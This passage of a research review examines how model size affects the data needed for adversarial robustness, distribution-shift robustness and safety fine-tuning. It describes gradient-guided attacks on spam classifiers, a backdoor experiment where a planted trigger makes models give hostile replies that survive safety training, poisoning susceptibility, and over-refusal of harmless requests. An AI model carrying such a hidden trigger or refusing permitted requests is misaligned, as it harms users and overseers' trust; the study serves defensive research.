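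A little adversarial training made attacks much harder. On the Spam task, an attacker who used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on one email succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. So if both sides double their compute, the attack succeeds more often. The defender does even worse if the attacker moves the string to a new position.

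This comparison counts the compute used to attack a single input, while the defender trains once for all inputs. An attacker who wants to get a million spam emails past the filter may have to run the attack a million times, unless the same string works for many of them.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, because attacks needed more compute relative to adversarial training. If this trend continues, a sufficiently large model could take less compute to defend than to attack, but no model in the experiments had reached that point.

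Tests with too little attack compute can make adversarial training look better than it is. Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model before and after training it on simple text edits. Training cut the attack success rate from 72% to 9% when the attack search was short, but only from 99.7% to 78% when it was longer. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore depends on both the target and the strength of the test attack.

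### How the number of examples changes with size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how many examples larger models save. Canale used data released by Howe and colleagues, and he registered his method and decision rule before looking at the results, which makes it harder to choose, even unintentionally, an analysis that gives a striking answer.

The main analysis covers eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on the Spam task, with two training runs per size. Canale measured how much adversarial training each run needed to reduce the success rate of a gradient-guided attack with 128 search steps to 10%. The rate had to stay at or below 10% at the next test, and accuracy on unaltered emails had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. All 16 runs met these conditions.

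With $N$ parameters, the fitted relationships are

$$\text{examples}\propto N^{-0.42},\qquad \text{compute}\propto N^{0.60}$$

The 95% intervals are −0.52 to −0.31 for the first exponent and 0.42 to 0.78 for the second. The table shows what they mean for larger models, using conversions that are not in the paper.

| Parameters | Examples needed | Adversarial training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
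| 2 times as many | 75% (70% to 81%) | 1.5 times as much (1.3 to 1.7) |
| 10 times as many | 38% (30% to 49%) | 4 times as much (2.6 to 6) |
| 100 times as many | 14% (9% to 24%) | 16 times as much (7 to 36) |

The two exponents are consistent. Compute per example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters $N$, so if the number of examples falls as $N^{-0.42}$, total compute should grow as about $N^{0.58}$. The example count includes repeated examples, but every round adds 200 newly attacked emails and trains on 1,000 examples, so the number of new attacks falls at the same rate.

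Larger models need more adversarial training compute to reach the target, but their pretraining compute grows faster. Over the range of models, the adversarial training needed fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to about 0.03%. A company that has already pretrained a larger model would therefore need proportionally less additional compute to make it robust in this way.

Canale applied the same method to three other tasks. The last column is a rough conversion from the compute exponent, except for Spam, where he fitted the number of examples directly.

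| Task | Compute exponent | 95% interval | Examples needed with 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 38% |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | about 22% |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | about 25% |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | about 31% |

A compute exponent below 1 means larger models needed fewer examples. Canale's registered rule required the exponent's whole interval, widened to allow for the number of analyses, to be below 0.9. Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch met this rule. WordLength narrowly missed it, so he calls that result undetermined.

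The choice of attack used in training mattered more than model size. When Howe and colleagues trained on random strings, none of the models Canale analysed reached the 10% target against the gradient-guided attack. The attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. We therefore can't say how the number of examples needed with this training method changes with model size, or whether any number would be enough.

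### Why the estimate is uncertain

The biggest problem with the estimate is that the training schedule changed with model size. Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds for the smallest model and 5 for the largest one in Canale's analysis, so that each would use similar compute. They also increased the number of search steps in the attack from 8 to 64 over the planned rounds. After five rounds, the largest model had trained on attacks with up to 64 steps, while the smallest had trained on attacks with up to about 13. The small model may have needed more examples partly because its early examples were too easy.

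Canale points out this problem and checks the four smallest models, which all had the same schedule. Their compute exponent is 0.25, which would mean an even larger saving in examples. But the 95% interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, so this check gives little information about the size of the saving and none about larger models.

Other checks gave similar results. Changing the target to 5% or 20% gave compute exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and using a weaker test attack gave 0.50. Leaving out one model size at a time gave values between 0.55 and 0.66. The exponent may also rise with model size, which would mean smaller savings in examples for larger models, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). The largest model in the analysis has 2.6 billion parameters, so applying the formula to the much larger models that companies now use would be risky.

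Part of the saving could also come from larger models starting closer to Canale's target, which is the same for every model. He found this problem in a separate fine-tuning pilot, where one apparent benefit of size became much weaker once he set each model's target relative to its starting point.

### A smaller extra cost or better learning?

In these experiments, larger models need fewer attacked examples after ordinary fine-tuning. If we count attacked versions as examples, this is close to a direct measurement of the extra data that robust generalization requires. But larger pretrained models also tend to need less data for ordinary tasks, and the drop in attacked examples might just be another case of this.

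To find out whether scale reduces the extra data needed for robustness, we would need to know how many unaltered examples each model requires for ordinary accuracy. Suppose a small model needs 2,000 unaltered emails for ordinary accuracy and then 10,000 attacked ones for robustness. By Canale's estimate, a model ten times as large would need about 3,800 attacked emails.

| Unaltered emails the larger model needs | Attacked emails per unaltered email | Change from the small model's ratio of 5 |
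|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.5 | size helps more with robustness |
| 760 | 5 | size helps equally with both |
| 200 | 19 | size helps more with ordinary learning |

Howe and colleagues' data don't show which row is right, because every model trained on 20,000 unaltered examples, whether or not it needed that many. On PasswordMatch, the smallest and largest models both reached 99.5% accuracy before the attack, but the largest might have done so with far fewer examples. Their equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that size helped only with robustness. Answering the question would require learning curves for each model on both unaltered and attacked inputs.

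Research on search engines suggests that model size may help more with ordinary learning than with robust learning. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 million to 87 million parameters to find relevant passages for a query, using 30,000 to 480,000 training pairs. Ordinary performance depended more on model size, while robustness depended more on the amount of data. Their measure of robustness included natural distribution shift as well as attacks. Under attack, the trends were noisy for ordinary models but regular after adversarial training.

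If attacked text classifiers follow the same pattern, increasing model size would reduce the number of examples needed for ordinary generalization faster than the number needed for robust generalization. But Liu, de Rijke and colleagues varied the amount of data only for their largest models, so they couldn't measure how many examples each model size needed either.

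## Does scale save data under natural distribution shift?

The experiments on attacked text couldn't show whether larger models need less data for robustness in particular or for learning in general. Researchers who study natural distribution shift, where there is no attacker, have a measure that separates the two. In most of their studies, larger models do better on shifted data mainly because they are better at the task in general. More varied pretraining data helps with shifted data in particular more often than model size does.

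### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues compare each model's accuracy on shifted images with what its accuracy on ordinary test images predicts. To explain why, they give the example of a model that correctly classifies 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones, and another that correctly classifies 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on shifted images, but it loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses 5.

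They tested 78 ordinary ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, a newer test set that closely follows the original's collection process. On suitably rescaled axes, the models' accuracies on the old and new test sets fell almost exactly on a line. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for an ordinary accuracy of $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f)-\beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}(f)\right)$$

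A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Training that raises effective robustness can also lower accuracy under the shift. In a test with nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks scored 6.7 points above the line on average. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network, were on average less accurate on these frames than the ordinary version.

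In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models and found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs and several versions of CIFAR-10. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on ImageNet left models on the line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but put them on a different line for the wildlife photographs.

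Under some shifts, ordinary and shifted accuracy don't fall on a line. Among models that were 95% accurate on cancer tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the same as random guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when the training data has wrong labels and many irrelevant features, models with higher ordinary accuracy can do worse on shifted data.

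### From the line to the number of examples

When all models do lie on one line, the line also tells us how much data the shift costs. Reaching an accuracy of $a$ on shifted data requires an ordinary accuracy of $\beta^{-1}(a)$, so a model of scale $s$ needs

$$n_{\mathrm{shift}}(s,a)=n_{\mathrm{std}}\left(s,\beta^{-1}(a)\right)$$

examples. The shift acts like a stricter target on ordinary data.

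For example, suppose any model with 95% accuracy on ordinary data has 90% accuracy on shifted data, and a small model needs 1,000 examples to reach 90% on ordinary data and 4,000 to reach 95%. (These numbers are invented.) The small model then needs 4,000 examples to reach 90% on shifted data, four times as many as on ordinary data. If a larger model needs half as many examples for every ordinary target, it reaches 90% on ordinary data with 500 examples and on shifted data with 2,000, so the ratio is still four.

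If the learning curves keep the same shape, only effective robustness can lower that ratio. If the larger model needed only 93% ordinary accuracy to reach 90% on shifted data, and its error fell as the inverse square root of the number of examples, it would need about 1,000 examples instead of 2,000. The ratio would then be about two.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, was one of the first models with high effective robustness on many natural shifts. Its accuracy drops by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. CLIP differs from those models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these differences made it more robust.

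The number of images was unlikely to explain CLIP's robustness, because training on random subsets of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness. To test whether the captions explained it, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their text and another to predict the usual class labels. The two networks had similar effective robustness, far below CLIP's.

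They then tried to get the robustness without the captions. They started with 15 million varied Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training produces effective robustness. They trained a network first on the pictures alone, then on 1.7 million of them whose text contained the name of an ImageNet class.

| Training on the Flickr photographs | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
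|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures, then class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two had similar effective robustness. Neither the wording of CLIP's text prompts nor its loss function explained its robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the robustness came almost entirely from the variety of the training images. Captions helped indirectly by allowing training on varied web images that nobody has sorted into classes.

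Large datasets don't guarantee this benefit. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, two networks trained on the same collection of 300 million images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.2 points. The training method can also matter. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on gradually increasing changes such as snow or a cartoon style. With the same data and model size, networks that first learned without labels were more robust than networks trained only on labels. In one part of the test, they lost 5 points of accuracy, while the networks trained only on labels lost 7. However, the benchmark measures the drop in accuracy rather than effective robustness.

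### Whisper's sizes and its training data

Speech recognition offers a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI trained several sizes of its Whisper model on the same 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the models on standard datasets they had not used for training.

One of these datasets is LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings. The table compares Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a model trained first on unlabelled audio and then on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech. The error rate is roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words per hundred spoken. The averages come from the published results for 13 other English test sets, including phone calls, meetings and a noisier part of LibriSpeech.

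| Model | Parameters | Error on clean LibriSpeech | Average error on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 7.6% | 25.4% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 3.4% | 14.8% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 2.9% | 13.0% |
| Whisper large | 1.55 billion | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | | 3.3% | 33.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | | 2.7% | 29.3% |

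The large versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 are equally accurate on clean LibriSpeech, but Whisper's average error on other recordings is about 55% lower. The small version of Whisper has almost the same advantage over the base version of wav2vec 2.0, so the advantage seems to come from the training data and method. Larger Whisper models improve on familiar and unfamiliar recordings together, although going from 769 million to 1.55 billion parameters made almost no difference in English.

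Radford and colleagues also kept model size fixed and varied the amount of data, training the medium model on random subsets. Its average error on English fell from 30.5% with 3,400 hours to 14.4% with 13,600 hours and 10.9% with 54,500 hours. The full 681,000 hours lowered it only to 9.9%. Performance may have been approaching the human level, or the model may have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from all the data.

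Whisper needs no examples from a new test set, but it was pretrained on about 700 times as much transcribed audio as the 960 hours in LibriSpeech. The transcripts were easy to collect because they were already on the internet. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, calls Whisper the most prominent example of this approach and suggests that large, varied datasets can replace carefully checked ones.

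### Learning curves for text models

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment close to the one missing for attacked text. They trained models on different-sized subsets of the training data and estimated how many examples each model needed to reach a given ordinary accuracy. They then compared accuracy on shifted data between models with equal ordinary accuracy.

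The study covers 14 datasets and three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), judging whether a review is positive (sentiment), and finding the answer to a question in a passage (question answering). The shifted data comes from other sources, such as medical notes for inference and biomedical texts for question answering.

The researchers tried three ways to reduce the need for examples. They compared five sizes of the language model BERT, with 2 to 24 layers, and versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. They also rewrote the task as a natural-language prompt before fine-tuning. Each comparison changed only one factor, so the effects of model size and pretraining data are separate.

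| Change | Examples needed for ordinary accuracy | Inference, effective robustness | Sentiment, effective robustness | Questions, effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | fewer | about the same | higher | about the same |
| More pretraining data | fewer | higher | higher | about the same |
| Prompts | fewer, if examples are scarce | higher, if examples are scarce | higher, if examples are scarce | not tested |

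On the inference and question tasks, larger models therefore saved data on shifted inputs only because they learned the ordinary task faster. They had an additional advantage on sentiment, and more pretraining data gave an additional advantage on two tasks. The benefit of prompts disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment.

These are averages, and individual shifts can go the other way. When the models were trained on single sentences from film reviews and tested on whole reviews, the larger ones did better on the sentences but no better on the reviews. Liu and colleagues explain that a larger model doesn't help with texts much longer than those in training. The larger models therefore needed less data for the sentences but not for the reviews, which worsened the ratio between the two data requirements.

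All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards (the largest BERT has 340 million parameters), so the results may not hold for current models.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

A pretrained model may handle a shift well because of a few unusual examples in its task data. In MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs labeled for whether the second sentence follows from the first, pairs that share many words usually have the label "follows", so a model can get many answers right by counting shared words. This shortcut fails on HANS, a test set built to expose it. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists", although every word in the second sentence appears in the first.

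Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 examples in MNLI that contradict the shortcut, or about one in 540. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on HANS.

| Model | Pretraining text | Ordinary accuracy (MNLI) | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
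| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

On HANS, the large model scored 9 points higher than the base model for BERT and 3 points higher for RoBERTa, with both sizes pretrained on the same text. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, raised the score by 12 points for the base model and 6 for the large one. Most of that gain could be due to the additional text, though RoBERTa's training procedure was also different.

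Tu and colleagues then removed the training examples that contradicted the shortcut, starting with those where the sentences shared the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell until most pretrained models did no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from a small number of counterexamples to ignore shared words, but it didn't help without those counterexamples. The largest RoBERTa did slightly better than the others as counterexamples became scarcer.

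The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how complicated the pattern is. In a second task, models had to recognize whether two questions mean the same thing. The shifted test set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" With 247 counterexamples in the training data, every pretrained model scored between 36% and 43% on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples like those in each test set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with about 12,000 examples.

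Extra compute can help a model learn from the counterexamples already in its training data. Ordinary accuracy levelled off after about three passes over the training data, but accuracy on the shifted sets kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore conclude that the model needs more data when longer training would be enough.

Larger models don't always resist misleading patterns better. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested three sizes of Llama after training with such patterns. The table shows accuracy on an instruction-following task with the misleading pattern at 90%, the higher of two levels. DPO and KTO train a model on judgements of better and worse answers.

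| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| KTO | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |

Accuracy rises slightly with model size for DPO, falls slightly for supervised fine-tuning and shows no trend for KTO. The smallest model comes from a newer version of Llama, so even this comparison doesn't vary size alone.

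### Labels for a new hospital

Pretraining can save labelled data when a medical imaging system moves to a new hospital, which may use different scanners and see different patients. Labelling new images is expensive because it takes doctors' time. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) developed REMEDIS for this situation in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*. A network learns first from a very large collection of labelled everyday photographs, then from unlabelled medical images, and finally from labelled examples of the medical task.

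The researchers compared REMEDIS with networks trained without unlabelled medical images. Across six tasks, REMEDIS needed between 1.4% and 33.2% of the labels from the new site to match the best of these networks trained on all of them. It needed about 33% for recognizing skin conditions (roughly 5,700 of 17,322 cases) and 7% for detecting diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina (roughly 180 of 2,524 cases). The paper's figures for chest X-rays conflict. The researchers report that REMEDIS needed no labels from the new site, but their estimate of the hours saved implies about 17%.

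For three tasks, Azizi and colleagues also estimated how many labels from the new site a network needs to perform at a clinically useful level.

| Pretraining | Skin conditions (cases) | Chest X-rays (images) | Colorectal cancer survival (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 369 | 11,959 | 1,826 |
| 300 million photographs | 17 | 2,630 | 380 |
| 300 million photographs and unlabelled medical images (REMEDIS) | 0 | 1,179 | 43 |

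Each additional source of pretraining data reduces the number of labels needed. The target for chest X-rays is less strict than the others, because it is only the lower end of what clinicians achieve. The unlabelled images numbered about 207,000 for skin, 2.3 million for the retina and 50 million small patches for tissue slides. Hospitals have to collect and clean these images, but doctors don't have to label them.

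Some of the saving seems specific to the shift. On British mammograms like those in training, REMEDIS scored 0.870 and the network pretrained only on 300 million photographs scored 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On American mammograms, before any retraining, they scored 0.725 and 0.711. But the gain was clearly larger on shifted data than on ordinary data in only some of the six tasks. Azizi and colleagues didn't fit a line, so they couldn't calculate effective robustness.

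Newer medical models are much larger, but size alone doesn't seem to make them more robust. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) tested models pretrained on microscope images of tissue, including their robustness to changes in pixels and staining. Several mid-sized models were the most robust. Models with more than a billion parameters did no better and sometimes did worse, while the smallest models usually did badly. The paper attributes the differences mainly to model design and the variety of the pretraining data. However, it compared existing models that differed in size, design and pretraining data all at once, so the separate effect of each is uncertain.

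### Robots in new rooms

For robots, the number of examples can be a misleading measure of data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations of household tasks such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They then tested robots in rooms and with objects that were not in the training data.

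The distance from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of training rooms and objects. With a different object in each room, extra demonstrations stopped helping at about 50 per room, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 rooms. Robots trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts on four tasks. A score of 99% on the mouse task would require 1,191 rooms, according to the fitted curve.

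Lin and colleagues also varied the size of the network that processes the camera images while keeping the demonstrations fixed. All three sizes had DINOv2 pretraining, which learns from images without labels.

| Image network | Score on pouring water in new rooms |
|---|---|
| Small, pretrained | 0.66 |
| Base, pretrained | 0.81 |
| Large, pretrained | 0.90 |
| Large, no pretraining | 0.03 |

A larger image network helped a lot, but only when it was pretrained. Enlarging the part that chooses the robot's movements didn't help, and the scores from smallest to largest were 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83. Lin and colleagues tested these networks with only one set of demonstrations, so we don't know how many fewer training rooms the larger image network needs.

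Since then, many researchers have moved from training robots for one task to pretraining general models on many. Pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations needed for familiar tasks. In *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025), a model pretrained on videos of people succeeded in 77.0% of simulated attempts after 20 demonstrations, while a model without this pretraining reached 70.5% after 50. *RoboCasa365* (2026) also found that pretraining made learning more data-efficient, especially on multi-step tasks that were not in the pretraining data.

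Pretraining protects against some shifts more than others. According to *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a robot can inherit robustness to changes in images and instructions from a pretrained vision-language model whose weights stay frozen. Large changes in object positions require broader training, though not necessarily more demonstrations. Practice with gradually more varied starting positions gave about the same robustness as 50 demonstrations. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a different wall colour or lighting can still make a fine-tuned robot perform much worse.

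Larger robot models are not always better in new surroundings either. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) describes a very small model that outperformed several much larger ones in a simulated environment it had not trained in. The models also differed in design and training, so the result shows only that a better method can make up for smaller size.

The largest saving in demonstrations so far comes from using models without updating their weights. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), general-purpose AI models saw one demonstration of each of 50 tasks and rehearsed in a simulator. When the test scenes changed at random, three such models kept between 95% and 101% of their original success rate, although they had rehearsed only in unchanged scenes. Robot models trained on demonstrations kept at most 65%. The strongest of these, with 50 demonstrations per task, succeeded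 in 81.5% of unchanged scenes and 41.8% of changed ones. The general-purpose models need far fewer demonstrations, but they rely on much more pretraining and use additional compute to rehearse. They also differ from the trained robot models in method, data and size, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the saving is due to size.

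## How much safety fine-tuning data do larger models need?

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model to reduce a specific unwanted behaviour, such as giving false answers or helping with crimes. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to correct some of these behaviours. But most of the evidence comes from fixed sets of test questions, and in the most careful comparison this advantage shrinks among the largest models.

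Counting examples is also harder here than for a spam filter. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so developers also have to limit refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal).

### One recipe from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

In the Pythia data on attacked text classifiers, the training schedule changed with model size. Canale therefore ran his own pilot experiment with the same recipe at every size. He used the pretrained base versions of all seven Qwen2.5 language models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He again preregistered his method and decision rule.

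The pilot covers three behaviours that a developer can observe directly. Every question has two possible answers.

| Behaviour | Example of a training question | Answer used in training | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A journalist who doubts the value of language research asks whether it will do good | Whatever the model says when she doesn't introduce herself | Agrees with the person at most 55% of the time |
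| False answers | Has Nigeria won a Nobel Prize? | Yes | At most 10% false |
| Risky dispositions | Would you like to run your own small country? | Not at all | At most 5% risky |

Canale froze each model's own weights and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. He counted how many training examples each model needed to meet the target on two tests in a row. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. In the sycophancy test, a model could not pass by always choosing the same letter. He trained each size three times, except the largest, which he trained once.

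With $N$ parameters, the fitted relationships for two of the behaviours are

$$\text{examples}_{\text{false answers}}\propto N^{-1.05},\qquad \text{examples}_{\text{dispositions}}\propto N^{-0.52}$$

The table uses these exponents, and the one for sycophancy, to estimate how much safety fine-tuning data a model with ten times as many parameters would need. These estimates are not in the paper. The ranges are 95% intervals.

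| Behaviour | Examples needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 9% (4% to 17%) | 0.9 times as much (0.4 to 1.7) |
| Risky dispositions | 30% (23% to 40%) | 3 times as much (2.3 to 4) |
| Sycophancy | 68% (42% to 112%) | 7 times as much (4 to 11) |

For false answers, the number of examples needed falls about as fast as the compute per example rises as models get larger, so the total compute hardly changes. For sycophancy, the data are compatible with a large reduction or none, and Canale calls the result undetermined.

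The sycophancy result also shows that a single run can be misleading. Canale's one planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the next smaller models. He then added two more runs, which the table includes, and both needed only 128 to 256 examples.

How badly a model behaves before safety fine-tuning is a poor guide to how many examples it needs. Before fine-tuning, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, mostly because of political questions, but the larger models didn't need more examples to correct this. Risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48% before fine-tuning, with no trend by model size, yet larger models needed fewer examples to correct them.

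Training on one behaviour sometimes improved another. Teaching the models to give true answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14, though training against sycophancy barely changed either. Adding up the examples needed for each behaviour separately could therefore overstate the total needed.

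### Where the savings come from

Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the target for false answers largely because they started closer to it. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model gave a false answer to 53% of the questions and the largest to 12%, only 2 points above the target. After seeing the results, Canale added a check of how many examples each model needed to halve its own starting rate, rather than to reach the target.

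With this relative target, a model ten times as large needs about 37% as many examples, compared with 12% for the fixed target measured in the same way. The interval for the 37% estimate, widened to account for the number of analyses, extends to no saving. A head start is still useful to a developer who needs at most 10% false answers, but it means that pretraining had already produced much of the reduction in false answers. It doesn't show that a larger model learns more from each safety example. For dispositions, where models of all sizes started at similar rates, using the relative target made little difference.

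The reduction in examples needed also shrinks as models grow. Canale refitted the exponents without the smallest models. The table again shows the examples needed by a model with ten times as many parameters.

| Models included | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | 9% | 30% |
| 3 to 72 billion | 15% | 51% |
| 7 to 72 billion | 43% | 39% |

In a curved fit, the data saving at 72 billion parameters is close to zero for both behaviours, although the intervals are wide. Using the overall exponents to plan training for a much larger model would probably overestimate the saving.

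Canale repeated the experiment on five sizes of a newer model family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Both results replicated under his registered rule. The saving on false answers remained when he left out the smallest model and, this time, also when he used the relative target.

The result for dispositions is weaker because it depends on the smallest model. That model never met the target, since it lost too much general knowledge during training. Without it, a model ten times as large needs about 71% as many examples, with a 95% interval from 33% to 158%. Similarly, the smallest model in the first family met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and dispositions. The measured advantage of size is therefore partly due to very small models being unable to learn the correction without losing other abilities.

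### A planted behaviour

A developer may not know about every unwanted behaviour in a model. To study this case, Canale made five instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) give a fixed hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. He then trained the models on normal answers to harmless requests and tested whether the hostile reply disappeared.

When half of the training requests contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. At four of the five sizes, at least sixteen times as much data (4,096 examples) did not make up for leaving the trigger out of the requests. The exception was the model with 3 billion parameters. The two larger models still gave the hostile reply to most prompts with the trigger.

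Ordinary requests contain no information about the trigger, just as the unaltered demonstrations in Kumano's theory contain none about the attacker. But Canale planted the behaviour in a separate set of weights that safety training could counteract but not change, so behaviours that a model picks up in ordinary training may be easier or harder to remove. He also ran each test only once per model size.

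Larger models can also learn unwanted behaviour from fewer examples, and research that Canale cites found them more susceptible to poisoned training data.

### Safety data in Llama 2 and Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's released 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data in its fine-tuning mix than the 70-billion-parameter one to become comparably safe. The larger model was also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, so it achieved a better balance between unsafe answers and over-refusal. Meta therefore used different mixes for different model sizes.

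This agrees with the direction of Canale's results, and it comes from free-form answers instead of a choice between two letters. But the text doesn't give the proportions, so we can't turn the comparison into an exponent. A smaller proportion also may not mean fewer safety examples if the whole mix grows. And with only two sizes, we can't tell whether the proportion would keep falling beyond 70 billion parameters.

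*Llama 2* (2023) varied the amount of safety data directly. Meta's researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They scored the answers with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. With more safety data, the average safety score rose markedly and the lowest scores gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed about the same, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of helpfulness data.

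The experiment gives a learning curve for safety data but doesn't compare model sizes. Meta's researchers also report that models pretrained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. That would make sense if a model must learn to recognize hateful or dangerous text before it can learn to avoid it. If so, removing such text from pretraining could raise the number of safety examples needed later, and more pretraining data would help only if it included such text. The researchers don't quantify the effect of filtering.

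### A few hundred examples and their side effects

A small amount of safety data can make an ordinary chatbot much safer. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without the safety examples, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding as few as 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. Scores on general ability tests didn't fall.

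The pattern was similar for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, but Bianchi and colleagues point out that they didn't measure whether the number of examples needed for a given level of safety changes with model size.

They also found that safety examples can make a model overly cautious. After training on 2,000 of them, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to shoot a photo. In the Llama 2 experiment, the refusal rate on 210 deliberately tricky but harmless prompts rose from 15% to 27% as safety data increased. One model trained with all the safety data declined a role-play about going out for pizza because the prompt called pineapple on pizza an abomination.

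Over-refusal stayed at or below about 0.05% on ordinary requests, so a developer who tests only those would hardly notice it. People who often ask about medicine, crime or weapons for good reasons might still encounter it regularly.

How the example answers are written can matter more than how many there are. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares three kinds of safety answer for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: a refusal alone, a refusal with a reason, and a reason alone. In every case below, the model complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in two tests. The table shows how many harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered, so higher is better.

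| Safety examples | Refusal alone | Refusal with a reason | Reason alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |

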